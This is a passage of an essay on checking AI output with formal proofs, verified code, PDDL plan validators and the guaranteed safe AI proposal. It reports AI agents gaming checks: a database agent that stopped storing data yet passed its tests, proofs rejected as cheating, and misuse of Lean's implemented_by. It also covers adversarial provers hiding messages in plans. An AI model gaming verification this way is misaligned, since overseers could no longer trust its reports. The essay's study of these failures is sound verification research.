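Paulson's case for small kernels is convincing, but it doesn't require giving up stored proofs. Lean's developers are now simplifying the rules in its kernel and working on simpler checkers. Stored proofs are especially useful when the prover is untrusted, because they separate the prover's code from the check. If a system keeps no proof, anyone rechecking the theorem has to rerun the prover's code. With a stored proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people could download a file with no code in it and choose which checker to run.

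His objection about memory gets stronger as proofs grow. De Moura mentions a Lean project of more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of running external checkers does not scale that far. The Lean developers are working on a more compact export format and on checkers that can recheck only what has changed.

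## Asking for code with a proof that it meets its specification

A program is a formal object, so it is well suited to formal proof. The prover delivers the program, a *specification* (a formal statement of what the program must do) and a proof that the program meets it. The proof covers every input the specification allows, whereas tests cover only some. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes an AI coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and the database still passed its tests. It could not have met a specification that users can read back whatever they save, but someone has to think to include that requirement.

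### Solvers and proof assistants

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a similar tool for programs in Rust. With either, the prover writes the program and adds annotations. An *SMT solver*, a program that decides automatically whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can hold together, then looks for the proof. Here is the sum from 1 to n again, as a loop in Dafny:

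```dafny
method Sum(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures 2 * s == n * (n + 1)
{
  s := 0;
  var i: nat := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
    invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)
  {
    i := i + 1;
    s := s + i;
  }
}
```

The `ensures` line is the specification. Each `invariant` is a claim that must hold before the loop starts and after every pass. Dafny uses the solver to prove that both invariants hold when i and s are 0, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the `ensures` line when the loop stops at i = n. If someone deletes the line `invariant 2 * s == i * (i + 1)`, the program is still correct, but Dafny rejects it because the solver then has no information about the value of s after the loop.

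On this route, the prover therefore mainly has to find invariants that are strong enough to imply the result and still true on every pass. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), which studies a comparable tool for C, counts 61 errors in loop invariants that language models wrote. In a quarter of these errors the invariant was too weak, in a fifth it was too strong and in a fifth it was missing. A solver can also run out of time on a true condition, and the prover has to guess which extra hint would help. The recipient has to trust the solver and the program that generates its conditions, which together are much larger than a proof assistant's kernel.

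In Lean, Rocq or Isabelle, the prover constructs the proof as it would for a mathematical theorem. This usually takes more work, but the kernel checks every step, and the specification can use any mathematics in the library. The program can be written in Lean, which is also a programming language, or in a language such as C if somebody has defined the exact meaning of C programs inside the proof assistant.

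### What a specification of sorting leaves out

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists of numbers and writes this specification:

```lean
def InOrder (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·)
```

It requires every number in the output to be at most as large as the ones after it. A program that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets it, and the proof is one line:

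```lean
example : InOrder (fun _ => []) := fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The output must also be a rearrangement of the input:

```lean
def Sorts (sort : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

Returning the empty list now fails the specification unless the input is also empty. Each list of numbers has exactly one sorted rearrangement, so this specification fully determines the output. A prover could deliver insertion sort, which takes the numbers one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. The proof needs two lemmas: inserting a number into a sorted list leaves the list sorted, and insertion neither loses nor duplicates anything. The theorem then follows by induction on the length of the list.

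Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, discuss a variant in which the program sorts only every third element. Its specification needs a further clause, that all the other elements stay where they were. They deliberately leave out crashes and memory layout, which depend on the programming language. Even `Sorts` leaves a good deal unstated:

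- **Running time.** Insertion sort can need about 500 billion comparisons for a million numbers, while better methods need about 20 million. A program that tries every rearrangement until it finds one in order would also meet the specification.
- **Memory.** The program may make thousands of copies of the list along the way.
- **Overflow.** Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit. A C program stores a number in a fixed number of bits, and a sum that doesn't fit can come out small or negative.
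- **Faulty input.** The specification covers only lists of natural numbers, so it doesn't determine what happens when a file contains "n/a". If someone adapts it to decimal numbers in the usual computer format, no program can meet it, because that format includes a value called "not a number" that is not ≤ anything.
- **Ties.** If the list contains patients and the program sorts them by age, patients of the same age can come out in any order.
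- **Side effects.** In most languages, a program could sort the list correctly and also send a copy to a stranger.

Provers do use this freedom. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports five cases in which an AI agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. In those cases the agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. This is a reasonable trade if the recipient doesn't mind slower code. Otherwise, the recipient can have the program count its comparisons and require a proof that the count stays within a limit, or measure the speed with tests. Verus already requires a proof that arithmetic doesn't overflow.

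### Proving a specification that somebody else wrote

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, ran the largest early test. They gave nine models formal specifications, and each model had to write both the program and the proof. Models usually had five attempts per task and saw the error messages after each failure.

| Language | Tasks | Best single model | At least one of nine models |
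|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% | 26.8% |

Different tasks don't fully explain the gap. On problems all from VERINA, an earlier Lean benchmark, at least one model succeeded on 87% in Dafny, 47% in Verus and 25% in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the models had trained on Lean mathematics rather than Lean programs. The scores somewhat overstate how much useful work the models did, because in a hand-checked sample of successes, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

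CLEVER, another early Lean benchmark, has 161 small problems and sets a harder task. The model reads a description in prose, writes its own specification, proves it equivalent to a reference specification, and then writes a program with a proof. In the original evaluation, no system completed all of these steps on more than one problem.

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026; first released in May 2026 as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*) repeated the test with three agents that could search Mathlib and run Lean. Given the reference specification, the agent built on GPT-5.4 produced a program with a proof for 105 of the 161 problems, the one built on Claude Opus 4.6 for 104, and the one built on the open model Kimi K2.5 for 77. Many of the failures were due to errors in the benchmark, where 80 of the reference specifications were wrong. On the 78 problems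 without such defects, the GPT-5.4 agent succeeded on 72 and the Claude agent on 70.

*WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system for programs with loops and changing variables, which are closer to everyday code than Lean's functions. With Claude 4.5 Opus, it solved 62.1% of a corrected and translated version of CLEVER. On VERINA, the agents could also respond by proving that no program can meet the specification, and most of the models did so for 12 problems. A requirement should allow this response, because otherwise a prover facing an impossible specification can only fail or cheat.

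Each of these problems requires about one function. Ye and colleagues built 43 Lean projects from real software, with 2,705 specifications, and gave each agent 90 minutes per project. The best agent, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed 27 of the 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5's failures cluster in the hard projects, where many specifications depend on the same missing lemma. If each specification had an independent 87.3% chance of success, hardly any project would be complete, because the average project has 63 specifications. GPT-5.5 wrote a median of 65 lines of program per project but more than 1,000 lines of proof.

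A project that is 87% proved can still be wrong, because the program may violate one of the unproved specifications. Ye and colleagues also report that their checks rejected 14% of GPT-5.5's unproved specifications as cheating. One trick they screen for uses `implemented_by`, a legitimate Lean feature that attaches separate code to a function. The proof is then about the function's definition, while the computer runs the attached code. Neither the kernel nor the list of axioms reveals a mismatch between the two, so a recipient of verified Lean code has to search for this feature separately.

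The largest effort so far covers existing software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, or about 1.5 million per library (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). They are about the compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They don't need a full specification of each library, but they also don't show that a library computes the right answers.

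### Writing the specification

A model that can prove programs correct may not be able to write the right specification for them. In Sosso and colleagues' study, Claude proved programs correct against 34 of the flawed reference specifications. A finished proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification is right.

CLEVER's reference specifications contain some surprisingly simple mistakes. In 15 problems, they use "and" where they need "if … then". For example, if a program has to return a positive result for every positive input, the faulty version would read "for every n, n is positive and the result is positive". That is false at n = 0, so no program can meet it. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them.

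Claude wrote a valid specification for 159 of the 161 problems but could prove only 67 equivalent to the reference. Most of the difference comes from the faulty references and from 13 problems whose wording is ambiguous, usually about unusual inputs. The agents themselves decided which specifications were valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work, so the figure of 159 is less certain than the number of proofs, which Lean checked.

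Yang and colleagues tested six models on 164 short Python problems, and the models' scores look much worse. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote specifications that passed for 28% of the problems. To pass, a specification had to accept hundreds of correct input-output pairs, each with a proof in Rocq, and reject ten wrong ones. But when Gemini tried to prove that specifications written by human experts accept the correct pairs, it succeeded for only 30.5% of the problems. The 28% score may therefore reflect weak proving more than bad specifications.

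A clearer danger arises when the model sees the program before writing the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a requirement in prose together with a program that violates it. The models wrote a well-formed specification that followed the requirement for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Some specifications wrongly accepted the faulty program, and with GPT-5.5, 82% of these cases arose because the model had copied the program's behavior into the specification. This is another reason to settle the specification before the prover starts work, or at least to assign it to a system that has not seen the code.

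### What verified software has prevented

For most of its history, this kind of proof was practical only for a few critical programs. The best known is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes it as about 8,700 lines of C with a machine-checked proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. The proof, written in Isabelle, took about 20 person-years. It originally assumed that the C compiler, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly.

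CompCert, a C compiler, addresses the assumption that the compiler is correct. Its developers proved in Rocq that each step of the translation preserves the program's meaning. In 2011 researchers tested it with Csmith, a tool that feeds random programs to compilers. They found bugs in an unverified part of CompCert but none in its verified optimization steps, as kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts.

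That post repeats the experiment on code by AI. Ten agents had written lean-zip, a compression program in Lean, and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original for any file under one gigabyte. In April 2026 the post's author had Claude attack the program with more than 105 million generated inputs. It found no memory errors in the Lean code, which is remarkable for this kind of software, but it did find two bugs elsewhere:

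- The part that reads ZIP archives had no theorems. A 156-byte file that claims to contain several exabytes makes it request more memory than the machine has, and the program crashes.
- The runtime, C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses, computes the size of a memory block by adding 24 to the requested number of bytes. For a request near 2^64, the sum overflows and the runtime reserves about 23 bytes, so the data can spill into other memory.

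All three cases suggest that verification very reliably removes errors from the code it covers, so the remaining errors are in the code and assumptions around it.

That surrounding code can make up most of an ordinary program. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a blogging site that Claude Code wrote almost entirely in Lean, including the web pages. RealWorld is a standard example application with official tests, and the Lean version passes them. Its server code has 1,033 lines, fewer than the TypeScript, Go and C# versions it was compared with. Lean is therefore practical for such a program, but only a few facts about the site have proofs, and the author says such an app can "partly" be correct by construction.

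The libraries' design provides some protection. For example, the database library sends a user's text separately from the command, so the text can't run as a command. But the site connects to its database and hashes its passwords through C libraries, which Lean can't check. Leangineering warns that wherever no theorem applies, the code is only as reliable as its tests.

### Whether proofs just move the errors

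Critics argue that a proof about code only moves errors from the program into the specification, or into the formal model of the program and machine. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, think this criticism is half right. They have no doubt that such work finds bugs, and mention that the head of Claude Code had a model formalize one of Anthropic's software packages and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. But if a model reads TypeScript and describes it in Lean, the proofs are about the description, which may omit an error that the real program can run into.

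Researchers asked Claude to write a formal description of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data in agreement across several machines. Claude returned essentially the published description of the general method that Etcd uses. This answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. Descriptions written by leading AI models scored near 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real program.

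The prover can address the gap between model and program by writing the program directly in Lean, proving facts about the compiled code, or using a fixed translator instead of a language model. Tolmach and Klaus also suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which catches some differences but doesn't prove that there are none.

A wrong specification has no such remedy, because a person has to judge what the program is for. The usual reply is that a short specification is easier to review than a long program. `Sorts` is two lines long and stays the same if the prover replaces insertion sort with a faster method of a thousand lines. The reviewer reads it once, and each later version of the program needs only a new proof. A short specification can still be too weak. Two programs that return their input unchanged would satisfy lean-zip's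 theorem about compression and decompression, so the recipient also needs a theorem about the file format. But a reviewer can notice such a gap much more easily in a few lines than in a whole program.

The reply works less well when the specification is as long as the code. Suppose a post office charges $5 for parcels up to 2 kg, $9 up to 10 kg and $20 above that:

```lean
def fee (grams : Nat) : Nat :=
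  if grams ≤ 2000 then 5 else if grams ≤ 10000 then 9 else 20

theorem fee_spec (g : Nat) :
    (g ≤ 2000 → fee g = 5) ∧
    (2000 < g ∧ g ≤ 10000 → fee g = 9) ∧
    (10000 < g → fee g = 20) := ...
```

The specification is longer than the program and no easier to read. If one AI system wrote both and misread the price list, both contain the same mistake. The proof shows that the two agree for every weight, which is useful only if different people or systems wrote them from the price list. Accountants enter each transaction twice for a similar reason.

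A short property that follows from the purpose of the program can be a better choice. A heavier parcel should never cost less:

```lean
theorem fee_mono (a b : Nat) : a ≤ b → fee a ≤ fee b := ...
```

If someone types 90 instead of 9, this theorem becomes false, because a 5-kilogram parcel would cost more than an 11-kilogram one. The proof would not catch someone typing 8 instead of 9, because the theorem would still be true.

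The same approach works for large systems. The specification of seL4 has about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, so reviewing it is a big job. The team later proved short security properties of the specification, such as that a program can't change memory without permission. A reviewer can understand these properties without following all 4,900 lines, and they also hold for the C code because of the earlier proof.

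Sometimes there is no short summary to prove. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes how, in 2025, an expert had Claude formalize a paper he had written on reasoning about concurrent programs. Only about 1,232 of the 2,535 lines of Lean were proof. Someone would have had to audit the definitions in the other lines to be certain of the result, and the expert suspected that most formalizations can't be reduced to a few obviously correct definitions.

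### Which components to start with

The best candidates for a proof are components that have a short, rarely changing specification and whose errors do a lot of damage. Components that handle untrusted input are the highest priority, because an attacker can choose an input that the tests missed.

| Component | A property to prove first |
|---|---|
| Code that reads files and messages from outside | It never crashes, reads outside its memory or reserves more memory than a set limit |
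| Access control | Only the author of a comment can delete it |
| Encryption | The output equals the published formula for every key and message |
| Storage | Users can read back whatever they save |
| Payments | A transfer never changes the total amount of money |

For lean-zip, this order would have put the archive reader ahead of the compression method. A one-line limit on memory would have exposed the crash. The blogging site's web pages and programming interface delete comments through the same function, so one theorem about it would protect both.

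Heavily optimized routines are good candidates too, even when errors in them are less dangerous. A short, slow program can serve as the specification, and the prover has to show that its fast version always gives the same output. An agent can then try aggressive optimizations without anyone reviewing the new code for correctness.

Page layouts, price tables and most reports are a low priority for proof because their specifications would largely repeat the code, users notice many of the errors, and the rules change often. Tests and a few short properties such as `fee_mono` are usually enough.

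A proved component will usually have unproved code around it, and that code can break the component's assumptions. For example, it might pass an unsorted list to a routine that is correct only for sorted lists. The recipient should therefore require each proved component either to handle every possible input or to check its assumptions and return an error when they fail.

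## Asking for plans that a program can validate

A plan usually has to work from only one starting point, whereas a program has to work for every input its specification allows. A computer can therefore check a plan by stepping through it once, if someone has written down exactly what each step requires and changes. Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI, have written such descriptions since the early 1970s.

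They describe a situation by its *state*, the set of facts that hold at one moment, such as "the truck is in Paris". An *action* has preconditions, which must hold before it, and effects, which are facts it adds or removes. The *goal* is a condition on the final state. The usual language is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain with the example of a delivery truck. A domain file defines the possible actions, and a task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. The truck's `drive` action could look like this:

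```pddl
(:action drive
  :parameters (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (road ?from ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

To drive from one city to another, a truck must be in the first city, and a road must lead from there to the second. After the drive, the truck is in the second city and no longer in the first.

### Replaying a delivery

Suppose a truck and parcel A are in Paris, parcel B is in Lille, and both parcels must get to Brussels. Roads connect Paris with Lille and Lille with Brussels. An AI system delivers a plan of six actions, and a program called a *validator* replays it:

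| Step | Action | What the validator finds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load A in Paris | The truck and A are both in Paris, so A is now in the truck |
| 2 | Drive from Paris to Lille | The truck is in Paris and the road exists, so the truck is now in Lille |
| 3 | Drive from Lille to Brussels | The truck is in Lille and the road exists, so the truck is now in Brussels |
| 4 | Unload A in Brussels | A is in the truck and the truck is in Brussels, so A is now in Brussels |
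| 5 | Load B in Lille | The truck is not in Lille, so a precondition fails |
| 6 | Unload B in Brussels | Not reached |

The validator rejects the plan at step 5. Loading B between steps 2 and 3 fixes the plan. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) describes a validator as checking that it can parse each action, that each action's preconditions hold in the current state, and that the goal holds at the end.

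The standard validator, VAL, is an ordinary C++ program, and it has had bugs. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL could confuse two facts that differed only in where the spaces fell. If an action needed `(P OA OB)`, VAL would accept `(P O AOB)` instead, so an invalid plan with suitable names could pass.

Their own validator comes with a proof in Isabelle that it accepts a plan exactly when the task is well formed and the plan achieves the goal. The definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 224 lines of code in VAL, so a person can review it more easily. The program is about as fast as VAL on most of the competition tasks they tried, and the slowest plan took five seconds to validate. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the files or the command line, so users still have to trust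 that code.

As with any formal statement, the recipient should write or approve the domain file. If the prover leaves out the `road` precondition, its truck can drive from Paris to New York, and the validator will accept the plan. Automatic feedback is unlikely to reveal the omission. In *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026), a language model translates a prose description into PDDL, and a validator and a planning program give it up to five rounds of feedback. These tools can report that a file is malformed or that a task has no solution. But removing a precondition leaves the file well formed and can only make more plans valid, so neither tool would report an error. The paper also compares the resulting plans with reference plans, which a recipient with a new task doesn't have.

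### Long plans and short programs

Replaying a plan takes time roughly proportional to its length, since each action involves only a few facts. Finding a plan can be much harder. With n true-or-false facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states. Deciding whether any plan exists is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve using memory of at most a fixed power of the input's length, with no limit on time. A plan is a witness that the goal is achievable, but unlike a witness for an NP question, it can be exponentially longer than the task's description.

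The Tower of Hanoi is a familiar example. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk can move at a time, and a larger disk can never go on top of a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models produce all of these moves without a mistake. A model that errs on 1% of moves would normally fail after about a hundred. They therefore gave each move to a separate call of the model and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all wrong calls give the same wrong answer, the vote is right with probability

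1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

With p = 0.99, independent votes and k = 3, the chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right is about 34%. With k = 4 it is about 99%.

Voting makes a correct list likely, but a validator can settle the matter. At a million moves per second, it needs about one second for 20 disks. For the 64 disks of the original legend, it would need about 585,000 years. A short program that generates the moves is then a much better thing to ask for:

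```lean
def hanoi : Nat → Nat → Nat → Nat → List (Nat × Nat)
  | 0, _, _, _ => []
  | n + 1, a, b, c => hanoi n a c b ++ [(a, c)] ++ hanoi n b a c
```

`hanoi 20 1 2 3` lists the moves that take 20 disks from peg 1 to peg 3, with peg 2 as the spare. To move n + 1 disks, the program moves the n smaller ones to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the n smaller ones on top of it.

The proof is by induction on n. If the program can legally move the n smallest disks between any two pegs while the other disks stay where they are, it can also move n + 1 disks. Both calls for n disks are legal because a smaller disk can always go on top of a larger one. Between those calls, the largest of the n + 1 disks can move because there are no smaller disks on its own peg or the target peg. The same proof covers any number of disks.

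Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test how reliably models carry out long tasks. A recipient who only wants a correct plan should allow the prover to deliver a program with a proof whenever the plan has a regular pattern. For irregular plans, such as a day's deliveries in a city, the list of steps is usually short enough to replay.

### Language models with validators

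Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) that language models could not reliably plan or check their own plans, but could supply good guesses. In their LLM-Modulo design, a model proposes a plan, and external checkers accept it or send it back for another attempt. The system can fail to find a plan, but it never returns one that the checkers reject.

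*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) applied this design to OpenAI's o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering. The loop improved o1's results, but the researchers stopped a test on ten-city trips after four rounds because it had already cost $535. In some domains, a smaller, cheaper model did as well or better in the same kind of loop.

Newer models can plan with less help. Corrêa and colleagues created 360 new tasks in eight domains and checked every plan with VAL. The models received the PDDL files and could not use tools. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. Scorpion Maidu, a specialized planning program that had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234. One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps.

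To test how much the models relied on familiar words, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings. Gemini's score fell only to 231, while GPT-5's fell to 152. Gemini still identified four of the eight domains from their structure, so earlier exposure may have helped it there. But its score fell by only seven tasks in total on the other four.

The language models need far more computation. A large model needs a cluster of graphics chips, while Scorpion Maidu and its rivals run on a single processor core and typically finish within seconds. Which approach solves more tasks depends on the domain. Gemini solved 44 of 45 tasks about preparing sandwiches, compared with 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 tasks about planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu. Since the same validator can check plans from either system, a recipient can run both and keep any plan that passes.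 Together they solve at least 279 tasks, which is the total from taking the better score in each domain.

### Conditions of the form "never enter this state"

A plan can achieve its goal in an unacceptable way. In the repaired delivery plan, both parcels are in the truck between Lille and Brussels. If A contains food and B contains rat poison, the recipient may want to forbid this. *Temporal logic*, a logic for statements about what happens over time, has a symbol □ for "always", so the condition is:

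□ ¬(A is in the truck and B is in the truck)

For a fixed list of actions, the validator only has to test this condition in every state of the replay. The repaired plan violates it as soon as the driver loads B. The validator accepts an eight-action plan in which the truck takes A to Brussels, returns to Lille and fetches B. It can just as easily test conditions such as "the driver eventually unloads every parcel that was loaded", because the plan has an end.

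Checking takes more thought if actions can turn out in several ways. With two possible outcomes at each of 30 steps, there are over a billion possible histories. The prover can avoid listing them with an invariant, like the ones for loops in Dafny. Here the invariant is a set of safe states, and the prover has to prove three facts about it:

- The initial state is in the set.
- No forbidden state is in the set.
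- Every permitted action, whatever its outcome, leads from a state in the set to another state in the set.

It follows by induction that the system never enters a forbidden state. For the truck, one could make "the truck is empty" a precondition of loading. The states with at most one parcel in the truck then form an invariant, so every plan the validator accepts keeps the food and the poison apart.

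An invariant that contains no goal state proves that no plan exists. When a prover reports that a task is impossible, the recipient needs such a proof to tell an impossible task from a failed search. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) extends this kind of checkable evidence to tasks whose actions take time.

### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

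All these checks concern the model in the PDDL files, and a real road from Lille to Brussels may be closed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, nevertheless propose the same basic arrangement for controlling powerful AI systems that act in the world. It has three parts:

- A *world model* describes mathematically what would happen if the AI system's output went into effect.
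- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the output meets the specification in the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box, but every output has to pass the verifier before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part of this approach by how much safety it would provide. Among world models, a simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom, models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to agree with the laws of physics rank higher still. Their examples include translating computer code, self-driving cars, screening orders for DNA, and stabilizing the climate.

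They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan of n steps with a proof of safety is actually safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this bound is 98% for 20 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Shorter plans with a new check after each are therefore easier to trust, although somebody still has to justify ε with data.

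### What became of Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple launched the main test of these ideas at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme was originally meant to show that AI could do valuable work in physical systems while a verified "gatekeeper" checked its output.

Two changes have moved it away from that aim. In November 2025, ARIA announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it was cancelling the part that would have trained specialized AI systems. Dalrymple said that general models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to tools for writing models and proofs. It later dropped a planned funding call for physical applications and made cybersecurity the priority.

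Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme ends in late 2027. Physical systems remain a longer-term goal, and an existing team is still modelling drug companies' supply chains. ARIA has not tested the full proposal on a physical system, so it has not shown that the proposal fails, but it also won't soon have the large demonstration that could have answered the critics.

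### Whether a model of the world can be good enough

A common objection is that nobody can measure the starting conditions completely. Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can be accurate without being exact. It can put a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its value. Suppose a truck carries medicine that keeps for 13 hours, and the route has three stages of two to four hours each. The trip takes at most 12 hours, so the plan passes without a traffic forecast. But checking the worst case can also reject a plan that would have worked. If each stage could take five hours, the validator would reject the trip even on a day with empty roads.

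The limits can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore recommend a *runtime monitor*, a program that compares events with the model while the plan runs, and a simpler backup system that takes over when events depart from the model. The backup is needed because some systems, such as a moving car's controller, can't just be switched off. For the medicine, the monitor would raise an alarm when a stage exceeds four hours, and the backup would be to drive to the nearest cold store. Before each stage, the validator would have to confirm that a cold store will stay within reach. Ammann describes a similar design in which the verifier checks, only a few steps ahead, that the backup could still recover. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes, as a research vision, that AI agents learn models of this kind and correct them as they work.

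Biology is much harder. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann answers that a guarantee does not require predicting everything a virus does in the body. One could rule out infection by checking that none of the virus's proteins can get it into a human cell through interactions with proteins on the cell's surface. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann concedes that the wider screening system is beyond current capabilities. The check would still need a very reliable model of how proteins interact, and a DNA sequence that doesn't code for a virus can still be dangerous, for example if it codes for a toxin.

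To account for human behavior, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a model that allows a range of behavior and a plan that is safe for all of it. This works only if the range is narrow enough. If the model allows pedestrians to step into the road at any moment, a self-driving car can hardly pass anyone on a pavement at normal speed. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks how anyone could set such limits for human psychology, and the post offers no method. Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Large numbers of people can be easier to model. For example, the total energy demand of a million households is fairly predictable, even though nobody can say when any one of them will switch on its oven.

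Adversaries especially weaken the probabilistic argument. An error rate of one in a thousand describes accidents, but an attacker looks for the one case where the model is wrong. A proof can cover everything the model allows an attacker to do, but the attacker may do something the model leaves out, such as feeding false readings to the monitor. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

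A task usually has many valid plans, and an adversarial prover could choose one that has harmful effects outside the model or contains a hidden message. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the prover can only give that solution or decline. For a delivery task, the recipient of the plan could ask for the shortest plan and, if there are several, the first in alphabetical order. This proof is harder because it has to rule out every other plan.

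### Which plans pass

A replay is worth requiring for any plan with a usable model, but how much it establishes depends on how well the model fits.

| Plan | Fit of the model | What to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Moves in a puzzle with fixed rules | Exact | A full replay, or a program with a proof |
| Changes to a company's servers | Good, unless somebody else changes them at the same time | A replay, and a new check of the preconditions before each action |
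| Deliveries or a hospital rota | Good within stated limits | A proof for the worst case, a monitor and a backup plan |
| Control of a power grid | Well-understood physics, uncertain demand | Limits on demand, a monitor and a proved backup controller |
| An order for synthetic DNA | Good only for narrow conditions | A proof that the order contains no sequence on a list of known pathogens, without a claim that it is harmless |
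| A negotiation or an advertising campaign | Poor | Checks of the budget, dates and other fixed limits |

When a plan runs in the real world, the recipient can also recheck the remaining actions with the validator after each step, starting from the state that people or sensors have observed. If parcel B is in Paris instead of Lille, the validator finds the failed precondition before the truck leaves Paris.

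## Encoding a proof so that a few random readings suffice

Lean's kernel and a plan validator both check everything the prover delivers. Reading a few random lines instead would save work, but it would probably miss an isolated error. If exactly one line of a 17-million-line proof is false, someone who reads 1,000 random lines has about a 0.006% chance of finding it. That chance grows only in proportion to the number of lines read, so a 95% chance of finding the error requires reading about 16 million lines.

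A prover needs only one false step to deceive the verifier. Spot checks therefore depend on the prover first encoding the proof so that a single false step causes errors almost everywhere in the encoded version.

### The proposal of 1991

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* that every formal proof can be rewritten this way. They call the result a transparent proof. A verifier with a source of random numbers can check it in *polylogarithmic* time, meaning at most a fixed power of the logarithm of the proof's length. Logarithms grow very slowly. For a proof of 17 million lines, the base-2 logarithm is about 24, and for a proof with as many symbols as the visible universe has particles, it would be under 300.

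The rewriting makes the proof longer. For any ε above 0, it can turn a proof of length N into a transparent one of length at most about N^(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1 and N = 17 million, the proof grows about fivefold, ignoring constant factors. A smaller ε keeps the proof shorter but raises the exponent in the checking time.

They wanted to verify mathematical proofs too long for any person to check, such as the classification of finite simple groups, then estimated at 15,000 pages. They also wanted to verify computations run on machines that nobody has reason to trust. They wrote that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers", even if the supercomputers run unreliable software. An AI prover corresponds to one of these unreliable supercomputers.

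Two conditions on their result matter to a recipient. First, the verifier must know exactly which statement the proof is for. Someone who reads only a few places of a long formal statement won't notice that `0 < a` is missing, and the proof may be correct but for a slightly different theorem. Babai and colleagues therefore require the statement to be written in an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy that the encodings of any two different statements differ in a large share of places. A verifier who reads the whole statement, including its definitions, doesn't need this encoding.

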